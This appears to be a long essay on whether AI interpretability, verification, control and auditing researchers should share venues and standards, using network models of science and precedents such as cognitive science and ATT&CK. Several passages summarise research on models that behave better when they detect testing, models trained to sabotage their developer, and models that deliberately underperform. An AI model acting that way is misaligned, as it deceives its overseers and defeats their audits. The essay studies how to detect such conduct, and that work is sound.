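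A shorter proof usually guarantees less, because it has to assume the worst about everything it leaves out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. A proof therefore also tests an explanation, because the guarantee will be poor if the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, however plausible it sounds.

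The main obstacle is the irregular part of the weights that no explanation covers. Suppose it produces 1,000 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.3. But without information about their signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is useless.

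Later work has extended the approach to other small problems. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof was about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for somewhat under half of the networks. Earlier explanations of such networks yielded no useful guarantee, so the proofs exposed a gap that interpretability researchers had missed. There seems to be no comparable proof for a language model that people actually use.

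Here too, a mixed team was enough to combine the methods. Gross had written a doctoral thesis on computer-checked proofs before working on interpretability, so the connection between the fields may have come largely from one person's career. Closer contact between the fields might produce more people with both backgrounds, but it isn't clear how many the field needs while the method works only on very small models.

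### Internal evidence in system cards

AI companies usually release a model with a system card, a document describing its abilities and safety tests. Some cards now include analysis of the model's internals as well as behavioural tests. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic checked it for hidden goals and other faults. Anthropic's investigator agent, which has interpretability tools, found some notable behaviours in real models. A separate red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations at once, supplied findings for the Opus 4 card. In trials, it had found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out.

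Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, gives a better example of researchers using internal analysis to answer a question they could not answer with ordinary tests. The model's outputs often included statements that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Researchers found internal directions related to recognising tests, suppressed them and repeated some of the tests. Misaligned behaviour rose in some cases, which suggested that the original scores were somewhat too favourable. Suppressing a direction can have other effects on a model, so this doesn't prove that awareness of the test caused the whole difference, but the repeated tests still provide better evidence than the original scores alone.

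*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit process itself. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models at Anthropic and correctly identified the three trained to sabotage the company, without flagging the two harmless ones. With only three saboteurs, though, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding their sabotage, and the *AuditBench* results suggest that such training makes a big difference.

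### When a second method helps

A second check is useful mainly if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss a share $p$ of faults, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each misses 20%, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
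| 1 (the same faults escape both) | 20% |

If one check misses 200 of 1,000 faults, an independent second check with the same miss rate catches 160 of those 200. If the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only 80.

A mediocre second check that misses different faults from the first can be worth more than a good one that misses many of the same faults. If the first check misses 20% of faults and the second misses 50% independently, together they miss $0.2 \times 0.5$, or 10%. If the second misses only 20%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, together they miss 12%. Comparisons of steering methods with baselines rank each method on its own, so they can't show which pair would work best. The calculation also gives a reason for the strategic diversity that Reis and La Cava recommend.

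Zhong and colleagues derive a limit on how much an internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions an auditor has already seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output and $Y$ the model's decision on a new input $X$. The most that $W$ can improve the auditor's best possible accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If the tool reveals nothing new, the gain is zero, however well it works on its own. This fits their experiment, where relevance patching helped most when the model's own explanation was missing or false.

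Nobody seems to have measured such correlations for alignment techniques, but Dung and Mai's judgements give a rough idea. If exactly one of their seven failure conditions held, and each was equally likely, training on human feedback and training on AI feedback would fail together in five cases out of seven, while representation engineering and debate would fail together in only one.

Published successes can't show how often a second method adds nothing, because researchers who learn nothing new from one have less to publish. In some successes, the researchers also already knew the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform, reports that sparse autoencoders and some other techniques showed promise only after the game had ended and the researchers knew which models were underperforming on purpose. The researchers warn that this is not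 strong evidence that the techniques would have won the game. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

Benchmarks that test a fixed list of tools and report all the results are better evidence, and so far those results are mixed. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than about two percentage points.

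The same benchmark suggests that it may be better to run different checks separately than to give one investigator everything. With ordinary chat, the agent found excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64. With Petri's summaries, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animal welfare in 37. If separate runs fail independently, two chat runs would find the deference 46% of the time, compared with 74% for one chat run and one Petri run. The mixed pair would find the concern for animal welfare 97% of the time, slightly less than the 99.6% for two chat runs. An auditor who doesn't know which fault to look for would probably do better with the mixed pair.

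## Whether closer contact costs diversity or expertise

Defenders of separation predict that closer contact would do harm in two ways. Researchers who follow each other's work might all settle on the same method too soon, and researchers who divide their attention between fields might become less good at their own. Philosophers of science have studied the loss of diversity with mathematical models and simulations, and psychologists have run experiments on it. There is much less evidence about the loss of expertise, and hardly any of the research on either question is about AI.

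### Dividing researchers between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a scientific community should divide its effort when everyone agrees that one method is more promising than another. In the philosopher's simplest model, each extra person who uses a method raises its chance of success, but by less than the person before. With $n$ researchers, the chance is

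$$p\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $p$ is the most the method could ever achieve and $k$ measures how quickly it responds to effort.

Suppose six researchers can choose between a method with a ceiling of 60% and one with a ceiling of 40%, and that each extra person closes half the remaining gap to the ceiling. The chances of success are then $0.6(1 - 0.5^n)$ and $0.4(1 - 0.5^n)$. If all six use the better method, they succeed 59% of the time. If four use it and two use the other, the methods have chances of 56% and 30%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one method succeeds is

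$$1 - (1 - 0.5625)(1 - 0.30) = 0.69$$

The split does better because the sixth person on the better method adds only about one percentage point, while the first person on the weaker method has a 20% chance of success.

Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. That would make an even split of three and three slightly better than four and two. The shape of the curve matters much more. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. The table applies that curve to the same six researchers, assuming that a method needs all six to reach its ceiling:

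| Researchers on the better and weaker method | Chance of success if the first few people achieve most | Chance of success if a method needs all six |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 59% | 60% |
| 5 and 1 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 and 2 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 and 3 | 69% | 44% |

So spreading people out isn't always best in the model. Testing a steering method that takes few resources is probably closer to the middle column, since one person can learn a lot in a week. Reverse-engineering a large model may be closer to the right-hand column, and a small community that splits among many approaches to it could have too few people on each.

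Kitcher next asks how a community could reach a good split between two methods when everyone agrees which is better. If each researcher simply picks the better method, all six pick the same one. Kitcher suggests that ambition can help. Suppose the first group to succeed wins a prize, and each member of that group is equally likely to get it. With all six on the better method, each has about a 10% chance of the prize, while the first to switch would have a 20% chance. Researchers acting in their own interest therefore switch until four use the better method and two use the other, which is the best division in this example. Their chances are then 14% and 15%, respectively, and another switch would reduce the switcher's chance to about 12%.

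But they can only do this if they know roughly how many people are using each method and how well it is going. Researchers who never read each other's work could easily all choose the same approach, each group believing it was the only one. Kitcher's model therefore supports spreading effort across methods but gives no reason to avoid contact, and the prize mechanism depends on contact. Kitcher's historical example fits this too. In the 1920s and 1930s, during an open scientific dispute, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept the theory of continental drift going by continuing to develop it, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that it was impossible.

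The model also applies only to rival methods for one problem, such as two ways of finding the structure of a molecule. Interpretability, verification, control and refinement researchers mostly do different jobs, so the model mostly doesn't apply to researchers moving between those communities.

### How shared results can mislead a group

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) gives a more direct argument for limiting contact. Zollman imagines four medical researchers who can use an old treatment or a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

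The new treatment is better, but both of these researchers happen to get discouraging results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse. By Bayes' rule, anyone who learns of one such result should multiply their odds in favour of the new treatment by $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds. If everyone shares their results, all four researchers do this twice. Even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment drops from 66% to 46%, and that researcher goes back to the old treatment.

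The group then has no way to discover its mistake, because it already knows how well the old treatment works and using it more provides no evidence about the new one. If the new treatment is better, there is a 16% chance ($0.4 \times 0.4$) that both experiments give discouraging results. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other discouraging result, their estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and they would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the error.

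Something similar may have happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 an influential but flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach. They settled on acid as the cause of ulcers, and Warren and Marshall did not overturn that view until the 1980s.

Zollman then simulated larger groups with three communication patterns. In the *cycle*, researchers sit in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. The *wheel* adds one person at the centre who exchanges results with everybody. In the *complete* network, everyone sees everything. Across 10,000 runs per group size, groups in the cycle found the better option most often and those in the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six people. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had only just enough links to connect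 everyone, while the five fastest had all or nearly all the possible links.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran these simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the new option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. Over the 1,000 trials each researcher ran per round, the new option averaged only one more success, while chance typically moves the total by about 16, so a run of bad luck can easily mislead people. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new option's success rate to 51%, the cycle's advantage in a group of ten fell to less than two percentage points. At 52.5% it disappeared.

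The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle found the better option 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%, a difference of less than one percentage point. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, and the complete network took 20. If a round took a week, the cycle would take about 38 years and the complete network about five months.

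Less contact therefore helped only when the options were hard to tell apart, the group was small and each round produced little data. Rosenstock and colleagues showed that Zollman's result applies to a small range of cases, but they didn't refute it, since they never saw the complete network do better than the cycle. They also point out that the remedy is odd, because it withholds data from researchers when good data are scarce. In a 2016 preprint of the paper, they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version leaves this out of the abstract, and its discussion is more cautious, mentioning a few other studies with results like Zollman's.

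Their alternatives keep communication open. Some researchers can stubbornly keep testing an option that looks worse, or the community can demand more data before it drops a theory. Later work by Kummerfeld and Zollman supports the first idea, using simulated groups of eight in which people sometimes tried the option they thought inferior. Rosenstock and colleagues confirmed that the cycle did better than the complete network when people did this 5% of the time, and worse when they did it 35% of the time, although both differences shrank as the problem got easier. If enough people explore, sharing everything seems to be the better policy.

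Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, object that when someone finds a problem with a theory, its supporters look for an answer, so scientists do more than add up each other's results. In their simulation, each theory is a branching set of arguments that researchers gradually uncover. Arguments from one theory can attack those of another, and a theory gains credit for every argument its supporters can defend. Reading a colleague's findings also takes time away from research. Groups of 10 to 100 researchers shared nothing outside their own team, everything, or something in between.

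Teams that never shared with other teams were generally the slowest and the least likely to find the best theory. Beyond a moderate amount of sharing, more of it made some groups faster but had little effect on their accuracy. When teams didn't share, those whose members worked on different theories were much more successful than those whose members all worked on the same one. This is a reason to worry about isolated communities that are each built around one approach. However, Borg and colleagues used an easier test of success than Zollman did. They counted a run as a success if no theory had more supporters than the best one, whereas Zollman required everyone to reach the right answer.

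### Problems with dead ends

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two options. Another group of models has many possible solutions, and people can get stuck on a mediocre one. Suppose a solution consists of three yes-or-no choices, and its score depends on how many are "yes":

| Number of "yes" choices | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 |

Anna has no "yes" choices and scores 5. Ben has one and scores 4. If they change one choice at a time and keep only improvements, Anna is stuck, because any change lowers her score to 4. Ben can go from 4 to 6 and then to 10. But if Ben sees Anna's higher score and copies her solution, he gets stuck too, and neither finds the best answer.

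Lazer and Friedman simulated this in 2007 with many more choices. Their simulated people started from different solutions, improved them step by step and shared information with their neighbours in a network. When the choices hardly affected one another, well-connected groups did best, because anyone could find the answer and then only had to tell the others. When the choices depended on one another in complicated ways, as in the example, sparsely connected groups, in which people saw only those near them, eventually found better solutions than groups in which everyone saw everyone else.

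In 2012 Mason and Watts tested the idea by having people search for good solutions in eight different networks. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024), the fully connected networks did best even on complex problems with many dead ends. Lazer and Friedman's simulation predicts the opposite. The likely reason is that people copied less readily than the simulated searchers. They kept trying different things even though they could see everyone's results. In a similar experiment by Shore and others in 2015, people noticed what their neighbours were doing and avoided repeating it. In the example above, Ben would see that Anna was already working on her solution and look somewhere else.

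Reviewers disagree about what Mason and Watts showed. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, lists their study among experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped. However, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, describe the result as Smaldino and colleagues do. Barkoczi and Galesic also offer a way to reconcile the simulation with the experiment. They simulated ten networks and found that either kind could do better, depending on how people copied. On complex problems, the best rule they tried was to look at a few neighbours and copy a solution only if most of them had adopted it, and otherwise to keep searching alone.

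Other experiments do favour some separation. In 2008 Mason, Jones and Goldstone found that fully connected groups did better on a problem with one good solution, while groups with fewer links did better on a problem with several. The most relevant experiment for the AI communities is probably a game that Derex and Boyd reported in 2016. Players mixed ingredients into potions to stop a virus. A successful potion became a new ingredient, so early discoveries determined which later ones were possible, and the best potions combined discoveries from two lines of work. No fully connected group made them, but more than half of the partly connected groups did. The fully connected groups tended to follow one line and never develop the other.

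This resembles the hope that interpretability and verification could each develop something the other lacks. But the partly connected groups succeeded because they eventually exchanged their discoveries. The experiment therefore supports a period of separate development followed by contact, not full isolation.

Smaldino and colleagues find that, across many kinds of model, a group reaches better solutions if its members keep trying different things for a while, but they must eventually share the best solution. They call this pattern *transient diversity*. It can come from fewer links between members, larger teams, different starting points, different search habits, slower communication or a moderate reluctance to give up one's own ideas. When some of the sources other than fewer links are already present, well-connected networks often do better than sparse ones.

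Some of these alternatives require giving up very little. In *Better than best*, a simulation study of how people learn from each other, groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. Everyone still saw everyone's results. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) finds that timing can also help. If people worked on a problem together for at least one round before they began copying, a fully connected group had a better top result and a better average result than a group arranged in a line.

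Contact also differs from pressure to agree. In a simulation by Fazelpour and Steel that Smaldino and colleagues describe, pressure to conform to one's neighbours made a group less likely to settle on a good solution. A shared catalogue of findings gives researchers information without dictating what they work on. A merged field with one set of reviewers and one standard for good results would give them the same information, but also a career incentive to agree. The risk of losing diversity is therefore a much stronger argument against a merger than against a catalogue.

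### The evidence on expertise

The worry about expertise is plausible, since reading a neighbouring literature takes time away from one's own. Borg and colleagues included this lost time in their simulation, and communication still helped or at least did no harm. But they chose the amount of lost time themselves, and their simulated researchers never gained or lost any skill, so this is weak evidence about real people.

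Raimbault (2020), in *An agent-based model of interdisciplinary interactions in science*, simulates the choice between depth and breadth more directly. Each scientist has a range of interests along a line and picks collaborators whose interests overlap with their own to varying degrees. The simulation finds a trade-off between depth and interdisciplinarity, but this largely follows from how the paper defines them. It measures a project's depth by how much the two partners' interests overlap, and its interdisciplinarity by the total range they cover, so more overlap almost automatically means less range. The model also doesn't include learning or forgetting.

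Raimbault also analysed about 1.4 million papers, mostly in physics and computer science, and sorted them into communities by their citations. Most authors published in only one community. There was a second, smaller peak of authors with a diversity score of about 0.5, which is what someone gets by dividing their papers equally between two communities:

$$1 - (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.5$$

The peak might mean that quite a few scientists manage to work in two fields, but it may partly consist of beginners, because an author with only two papers, one in each community, gets the same score. The score also doesn't measure how good any of these people were at either field.

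Studies of interdisciplinary work usually count papers, citations or grants, which don't measure loss of expertise. Someone who starts working across two fields may publish less because their skills have declined, or because they are learning new terms, coordinating with more people or waiting for reviewers who understand the work. A grant application may fail more because of the panel than because of the applicant. Citations, on the other hand, can hide a loss of expertise. Raimbault cites one study in which interdisciplinary papers did better than mainstream ones over the long run, and another in which papers had the most impact at an intermediate level of interdisciplinarity. But a paper may attract citations from two fields just because both can use it, even if specialists in each could have done their part of it better.

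No study seems to have directly tested whether working in a second field weakens researchers' expertise in their first, though such a test wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could plant several technical mistakes in a paper on sparse autoencoders and give it to two groups of interpretability researchers with similar experience, one working only on interpretability and the other also publishing on verification. If the second group missed more of the mistakes, breadth might have reduced their skill, although people who choose to work in two fields may differ in other ways. Testing the same people before and after a year of joint work would deal with much of that problem.

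Research on teams suggests that specialists can often work together without becoming generalists. In a 2009 meta-analysis described by Smaldino and colleagues, Joshi and Roh compared several kinds of team diversity and found that only differences in members' specialist roles were consistently associated with better performance. The teams were not mainly scientific, and successful organisations may just be better at assembling mixed teams. Still, the finding fits the audits of language models described earlier, in which people with different skills worked on one problem without anyone having to master all of them.

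Putting specialists in the same room doesn't ensure that they share what only they know. In a 1985 experiment, Stasser and Titus asked groups of students to choose the best of several candidates. Everyone in a group knew some of the facts, but only one member knew each of the others. People mostly discussed what everyone already knew, so the facts that only one person had made little difference to the choice. At a joint AI conference, an auditor and an interpretability researcher might similarly spend their time on benchmark results they have both read. In a better session, each would explain a failure that the other couldn't have found.

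### What carries over to AI research

AI research differs from these models in ways that mostly make contact safer. In Zollman's example, the group can't recover once everyone gives up on the new treatment. In AI, a researcher can often download an abandoned method and test it again within days. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did something like this when they compared classical sparse coding with the sparse autoencoders that had largely replaced it. So a method dropped too early is less likely to stay lost, at least if its code and data are public. This is less true of experiments that require training a very large model, because few groups can afford to repeat them.

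Trying another method also disrupts a researcher's own work less than it does in the models. In the example with Anna and Ben, Ben has to give up his own solution to copy hers, but an interpretability researcher can run a linear probe as a baseline and still spend the rest of the year on circuits. Much of the contact that critics of separation want would only require researchers to compare their method with another, not adopt it.

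Many comparisons between AI methods are also easy in Zollman's sense. In the *AxBench* steering test, for example, prompting beat sparse autoencoders by so much that no plausible run of bad luck would reverse the result, so hiding it from anyone would have helped little. Smaller gaps need more care. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests, sparse coding was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than plain linear probes. On 1,000 examples, chance would typically move each method's accuracy by about 0.6 points, so a community that dropped probes after one such test would be making the mistake Zollman describes. A rule about how much data researchers need before abandoning a method would prevent this better than reducing communication would.

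The hardest choices are about long-term research programmes. No quick test can show whether reverse-engineering will ever explain a leading model well enough to guarantee its safety. Results arrive slowly and are hard to interpret, and few people work on each approach. Rosenstock and colleagues found that Zollman's effect was strongest under these conditions. Early disappointment could spread quickly through a well-connected field and end a programme that would have succeeded. Whole teams can also change direction at once, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when it made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kitcher thinks this can be useful, because a whole laboratory can give a neglected method the critical mass that one person can't. But it can also take most of the people away from a method in a few weeks.

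Funders can protect such programmes without reducing contact. They could reserve some long-term grants for approaches that most people consider unpromising, so that recipients can persist as du Toit did while still reading and discussing everything their critics publish.

Separating the four communities does little to prevent this kind of herding, because much of it happens within a community. In network terms, the mechanistic interpretability researchers who concentrated on sparse autoencoders were a dense cluster with few links to the outside. Removing more of those links wouldn't have made them try more things, but contact with outsiders who had different habits might have.

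The speed of AI progress is a stronger reason for contact. Developers release new leading models every few months, and a community that takes years to agree about one model may reach a reliable answer only after people have stopped using it. Slow agreement does less harm when the question is about a method that works on many models or a fault that new models inherit from old ones. But it is hard to justify anything like the hundredfold delay in the simulation of 100 researchers.

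Rapid change can also make findings outdated. A steering method that failed on a small model in 2025 may work on a larger one in 2026, and a detector that worked may stop working. In Zollman's model, the better treatment is always better, so a group needs diversity only until it finds that treatment. AI researchers have a reason to keep some diversity permanently and to retest discarded methods on new models. A shared record of which methods people tried on which model versions would make this much easier.

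These models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution and that team members have the same aims, which Smaldino and colleagues list among the main limits on applying them. Interpretability researchers may want a causal explanation while control researchers want a steering method with few side effects, so one group can accept the other's results and still continue its own work. Sharing results is therefore less likely to make everyone converge than in the simulations. The same disagreement makes it harder to tell when one community should adopt another's method, and more data won't settle that question if the two want different things.

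Where independent judgement matters, a short period of isolation may be enough to preserve it. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams make an image of the same black hole without contact, each with its own method. They compared the images only when all four had finished, and the similarity gave them more confidence in the result. Auditors of a new AI model could work the same way. Before seeing each other's reports, an interpretability team and a red team would each write down the faults they had found and predict how the model would behave on a set of new inputs. They would keep the benefit of making different mistakes while staying apart for only a few weeks.

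## What shared venues and standards have done in practice

If the middle position is right, a shared venue or standard should attract researchers from different groups and also lead them to cite each other more, write papers together and adopt each other's tools, while each group keeps its own methods. The last condition matters because a venue can meet the other three when one group has absorbed the rest. Hardly anyone has tested a venue this way, so much of the record consists of membership figures, disputed citation counts and editors' plans.

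### Neuroscience and cognitive science

Biecek and colleagues cite the Society for Neuroscience as their precedent but give no evidence of what it changed. The society began in 1969, and about 1,400 people attended its first annual meeting in 1971. Later meetings have often drawn more than 20,000. Neuroscientists evidently wanted a common forum, but attendance would have risen anyway as the field grew.

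Researchers from different fields had also begun to mix before the society existed. In 1962 the biologist Francis Schmitt set up the Neurosciences Research Program at MIT to connect people from biology, chemistry, physics and psychology. In 1966 Stephen Kuffler founded a neurobiology department at Harvard Medical School that brought together physiologists, anatomists and biochemists. So some of the contact between fields that people credit to the society may have helped to create it.

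Universities also set up neuroscience departments and doctoral programmes, so the field went beyond a shared forum and acquired most of the structure that Jacobs requires of a discipline. The older specialties survived inside it, as Biecek and colleagues say. Neuroscience is therefore a fair precedent for keeping distinct methods, but a poor one for sharing venues without becoming a discipline.

Cognitive science is the better documented case, and a less successful one. Its founders started a journal in 1977 and a society in 1979. A 1978 report for the Sloan Foundation named six contributing disciplines (psychology, AI, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology) and gave them the common goal of discovering how the mind represents and computes things.

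Four decades later, *What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) examined how far the disciplines had come together. The researchers looked at author affiliations in the journal *Cognitive Science*, citations between it and other journals, the subjects in which cognitive science faculty had earned their doctorates, and what universities taught undergraduates. They found that psychology had largely taken over the published research and that universities didn't agree on what a cognitive science student should learn. They concluded that the field had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field".

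Anthropology was the least represented discipline. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, reports from the same data that almost no affiliations in the 1,020 articles the journal had published since 2000 were in anthropology. The doctoral programmes had no faculty with a background in anthropology and no compulsory anthropology course.

A defender of cognitive science could reply that nobody promised a unified field. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, asked two of the founders about this. Don Norman answered that he had never expected a single coherent view of cognition. Allan Collins said they had just thought it would be good to have a journal about the connections between AI, psychology and computational linguistics. Both men were recalling events from 40 years earlier, but their answers fit the middle position well because they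 describe a shared forum rather than a merger of the fields.

Judged as a forum, though, cognitive science still has a problem, and Gentner agrees with Núñez and colleagues about it. In the issues Gentner sampled, psychologists went from about a quarter of the authors in 1978 to over half in 2008. Gentner also cites figures for the fields that authors listed when they submitted papers to the journal:

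| Field | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because authors could list several fields.) Psychology's share has fallen slightly, but the share from AI, one of the founding partners, has fallen by more than half. Gentner thinks many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that don't require thinking about cognition, which no venue could have prevented.

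Reviewing may have made the imbalance worse. According to Gentner, reviewers often insisted that a paper include an experiment on people, even when it offered a good computer simulation. People also recognise excellent work more easily in their own field. To see how a small bias could build up, suppose that psychology papers have a 30% chance of acceptance and other papers a 20% chance, and that each round of submissions has the same mix as the papers published in the round before. If psychology starts with a share $s_0$ and has a share $s_n$ after $n$ rounds, then

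$$\frac{s_n}{1-s_n} = 1.5^{\,n}\,\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

A field that starts with a quarter of the papers has 53% after three rounds and 72% after five, although nobody set out to exclude anyone. These figures use invented acceptance rates, and Bender gives a simpler reason for part of the imbalance. Psychology has ten to a hundred times as many potential contributors as anthropology, so even perfectly fair reviewers would accept far more psychology papers.

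Reviewers at a joint venue for AI model research could easily come to expect a benchmark result from every paper, as cognitive science reviewers came to expect an experiment. Interpretability researchers might then go back to their own workshops.

Several replies dispute the gloomier conclusions. In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) argue that the critics used the wrong criteria and that cognitive science is thriving. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts that the field did not develop as its founders expected, but calls it "alive and well".

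Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objects more specifically to the citation analysis, though he doesn't dispute that psychology is the most prominent discipline in the field. Núñez and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar journals or groups of journals, so each journal can sit on only one branch. If a journal had half its links with psychology, a quarter with linguistics and a quarter with computer science, the tree would probably put it with psychology and hide its other links. Schunn also points out that in the same trees, the core cognitive science journals drew closer together between 2000 and 2014 and moved away from traditional psychology journals.

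Other methods give a more positive picture. *Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community* examined co-authorship and topics in contributions to the Cognitive Science Society from 2000 to 2019, and its results suggest that the field became increasingly interdisciplinary. Alaşehir's doctoral thesis, *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, compared the texts of papers and found balanced engagement with psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science.

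These findings are compatible. If 70% of a society's members are psychologists and each starts writing papers with a linguist or a programmer, collaboration rises while psychology remains dominant. Cognitive science therefore seems to have done reasonably well at joint work but badly at keeping its smaller disciplines.

Citation counts can also miss influence. Bender gives the example of a 2008 article in *Cognitive Science* that involved anthropology. More than half of its 51 sources were anthropological, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals, so a count based on journals would have missed almost all of them. Any study of citations between the four AI communities would have the same problem with blog posts and workshop papers.

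There is some evidence that editors can correct an imbalance. The society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, commissions themed groups of papers and asks its editors to seek out neglected work. Bender found anthropological considerations in 13 of its first 42 themes, and counted 55 contributions (about 12%) that dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. Bender has a background in anthropology and searched for broad terms such as "cultur", so the 12% is probably on the high side. It is still far higher than the share in the main journal, which waits for submissions.

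### Common names and common tests

The best example of a shared vocabulary is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer networks. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, began it in 2013 for its own experiments and published it in 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has a number and a page that describes it, names groups known to have used it, and suggests how to detect or prevent it.

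Suppose one company reports that intruders "scraped logins from memory" and another reports that they "dumped credentials". Both can file the incident under the same technique code, T1003. A third company can then check whether its own software would detect that technique, and its red team can try it out. The red team, which breaks into systems, and the analysts, who read logs, don't have to learn each other's jobs. This is close to what supporters of the middle position hope for.

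Biecek and colleagues want their repository of findings about AI models to follow the precedent of ATT&CK, which they call an industry standard. That is fair, but they also write that it contains thousands of tactics and techniques, when it has hundreds. Its wide use doesn't show that it has prevented break-ins, and they cite no evidence that it has. A shared list can also create false confidence, because a company may mark a technique as covered after writing a rule that catches only one of the ten ways to carry it out.

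Two features of ATT&CK may be hard to copy. It mostly records what attackers did, which investigators can usually agree on more easily than AI researchers can agree on what counts as a "shortcut". It also has a single, publicly funded owner, MITRE. Public funding can still be unreliable. In April 2025, funding for another MITRE catalogue, a list of software vulnerabilities, almost lapsed before the US government extended the contract.

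VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for formal verification tools, sets a stricter standard for a much smaller group. Academics in the field have organised it since 2020. Each problem consists of a neural network in a common file format, ONNX, and a property to prove or disprove, written in another, VNN-LIB. For the X-ray property described earlier, the second file would in effect describe a counterexample, a slightly changed image with a different diagnosis. A tool disproves the property by finding such an image and proves it by showing that none exists. If it can do neither in the time allowed, it scores nothing. Participants supply many of the problems as well as the tools.

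Under the 2023 rules, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150. A tool that is right with probability $q$ should therefore answer only if

$$10q - 150(1-q) > 0$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 94%. The scoring rule is a standard of evidence, and the competitors can accept it because they all want proofs. Researchers who explain models and researchers who steer them would find it much harder to agree on one number.

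Common formats let anyone with a new tool compare it with its rivals without rewriting their problems. The competition's effect on the variety of approaches is less clear. One tool, α,β-CROWN, won every year from 2021 to 2025. Several other strong tools use the same general approach, which calculates limits on the network's output and splits the problem into smaller cases when those limits are too loose. This may be the best approach, or a yearly ranking may discourage people from developing anything that would lose at first.

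VNN-COMP also does little to connect different communities. Its usual problems concern only a network's inputs and outputs, so interpretability researchers have little reason to take part. ATT&CK spread between groups with different jobs partly because it only requires them to use the same names for things.

### Meetings between AI researchers

Attempts to bring AI communities together are more than a decade old. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and people worried about advanced AI. An open letter followed, along with a list of research priorities grouped under verification, validity, security and control. The institute then gave about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 research projects.

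The money probably had more effect than the headings. "Verification" in that document mostly meant proving that a system meets its specification, and "control" meant people's ability to correct a system already in use. Eleven years later, researchers still use both words in several ways, even though the vocabulary came from a respected meeting.

Later meetings have had narrower aims. The 2023 panel at BlackboxNLP addressed the split between the two interpretability communities, and the groups have since grown closer. But mechanistic researchers were already starting to publish at academic conferences that year, so the panel can't account for much of that change.

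The Alignment Workshops, which also began in 2023, bring together researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits for talks and private conversations. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, now runs them. Attendance is by invitation, so attendees are probably more open to alignment research than colleagues who do not attend. Attendees who later write papers together might have done so without the workshops.

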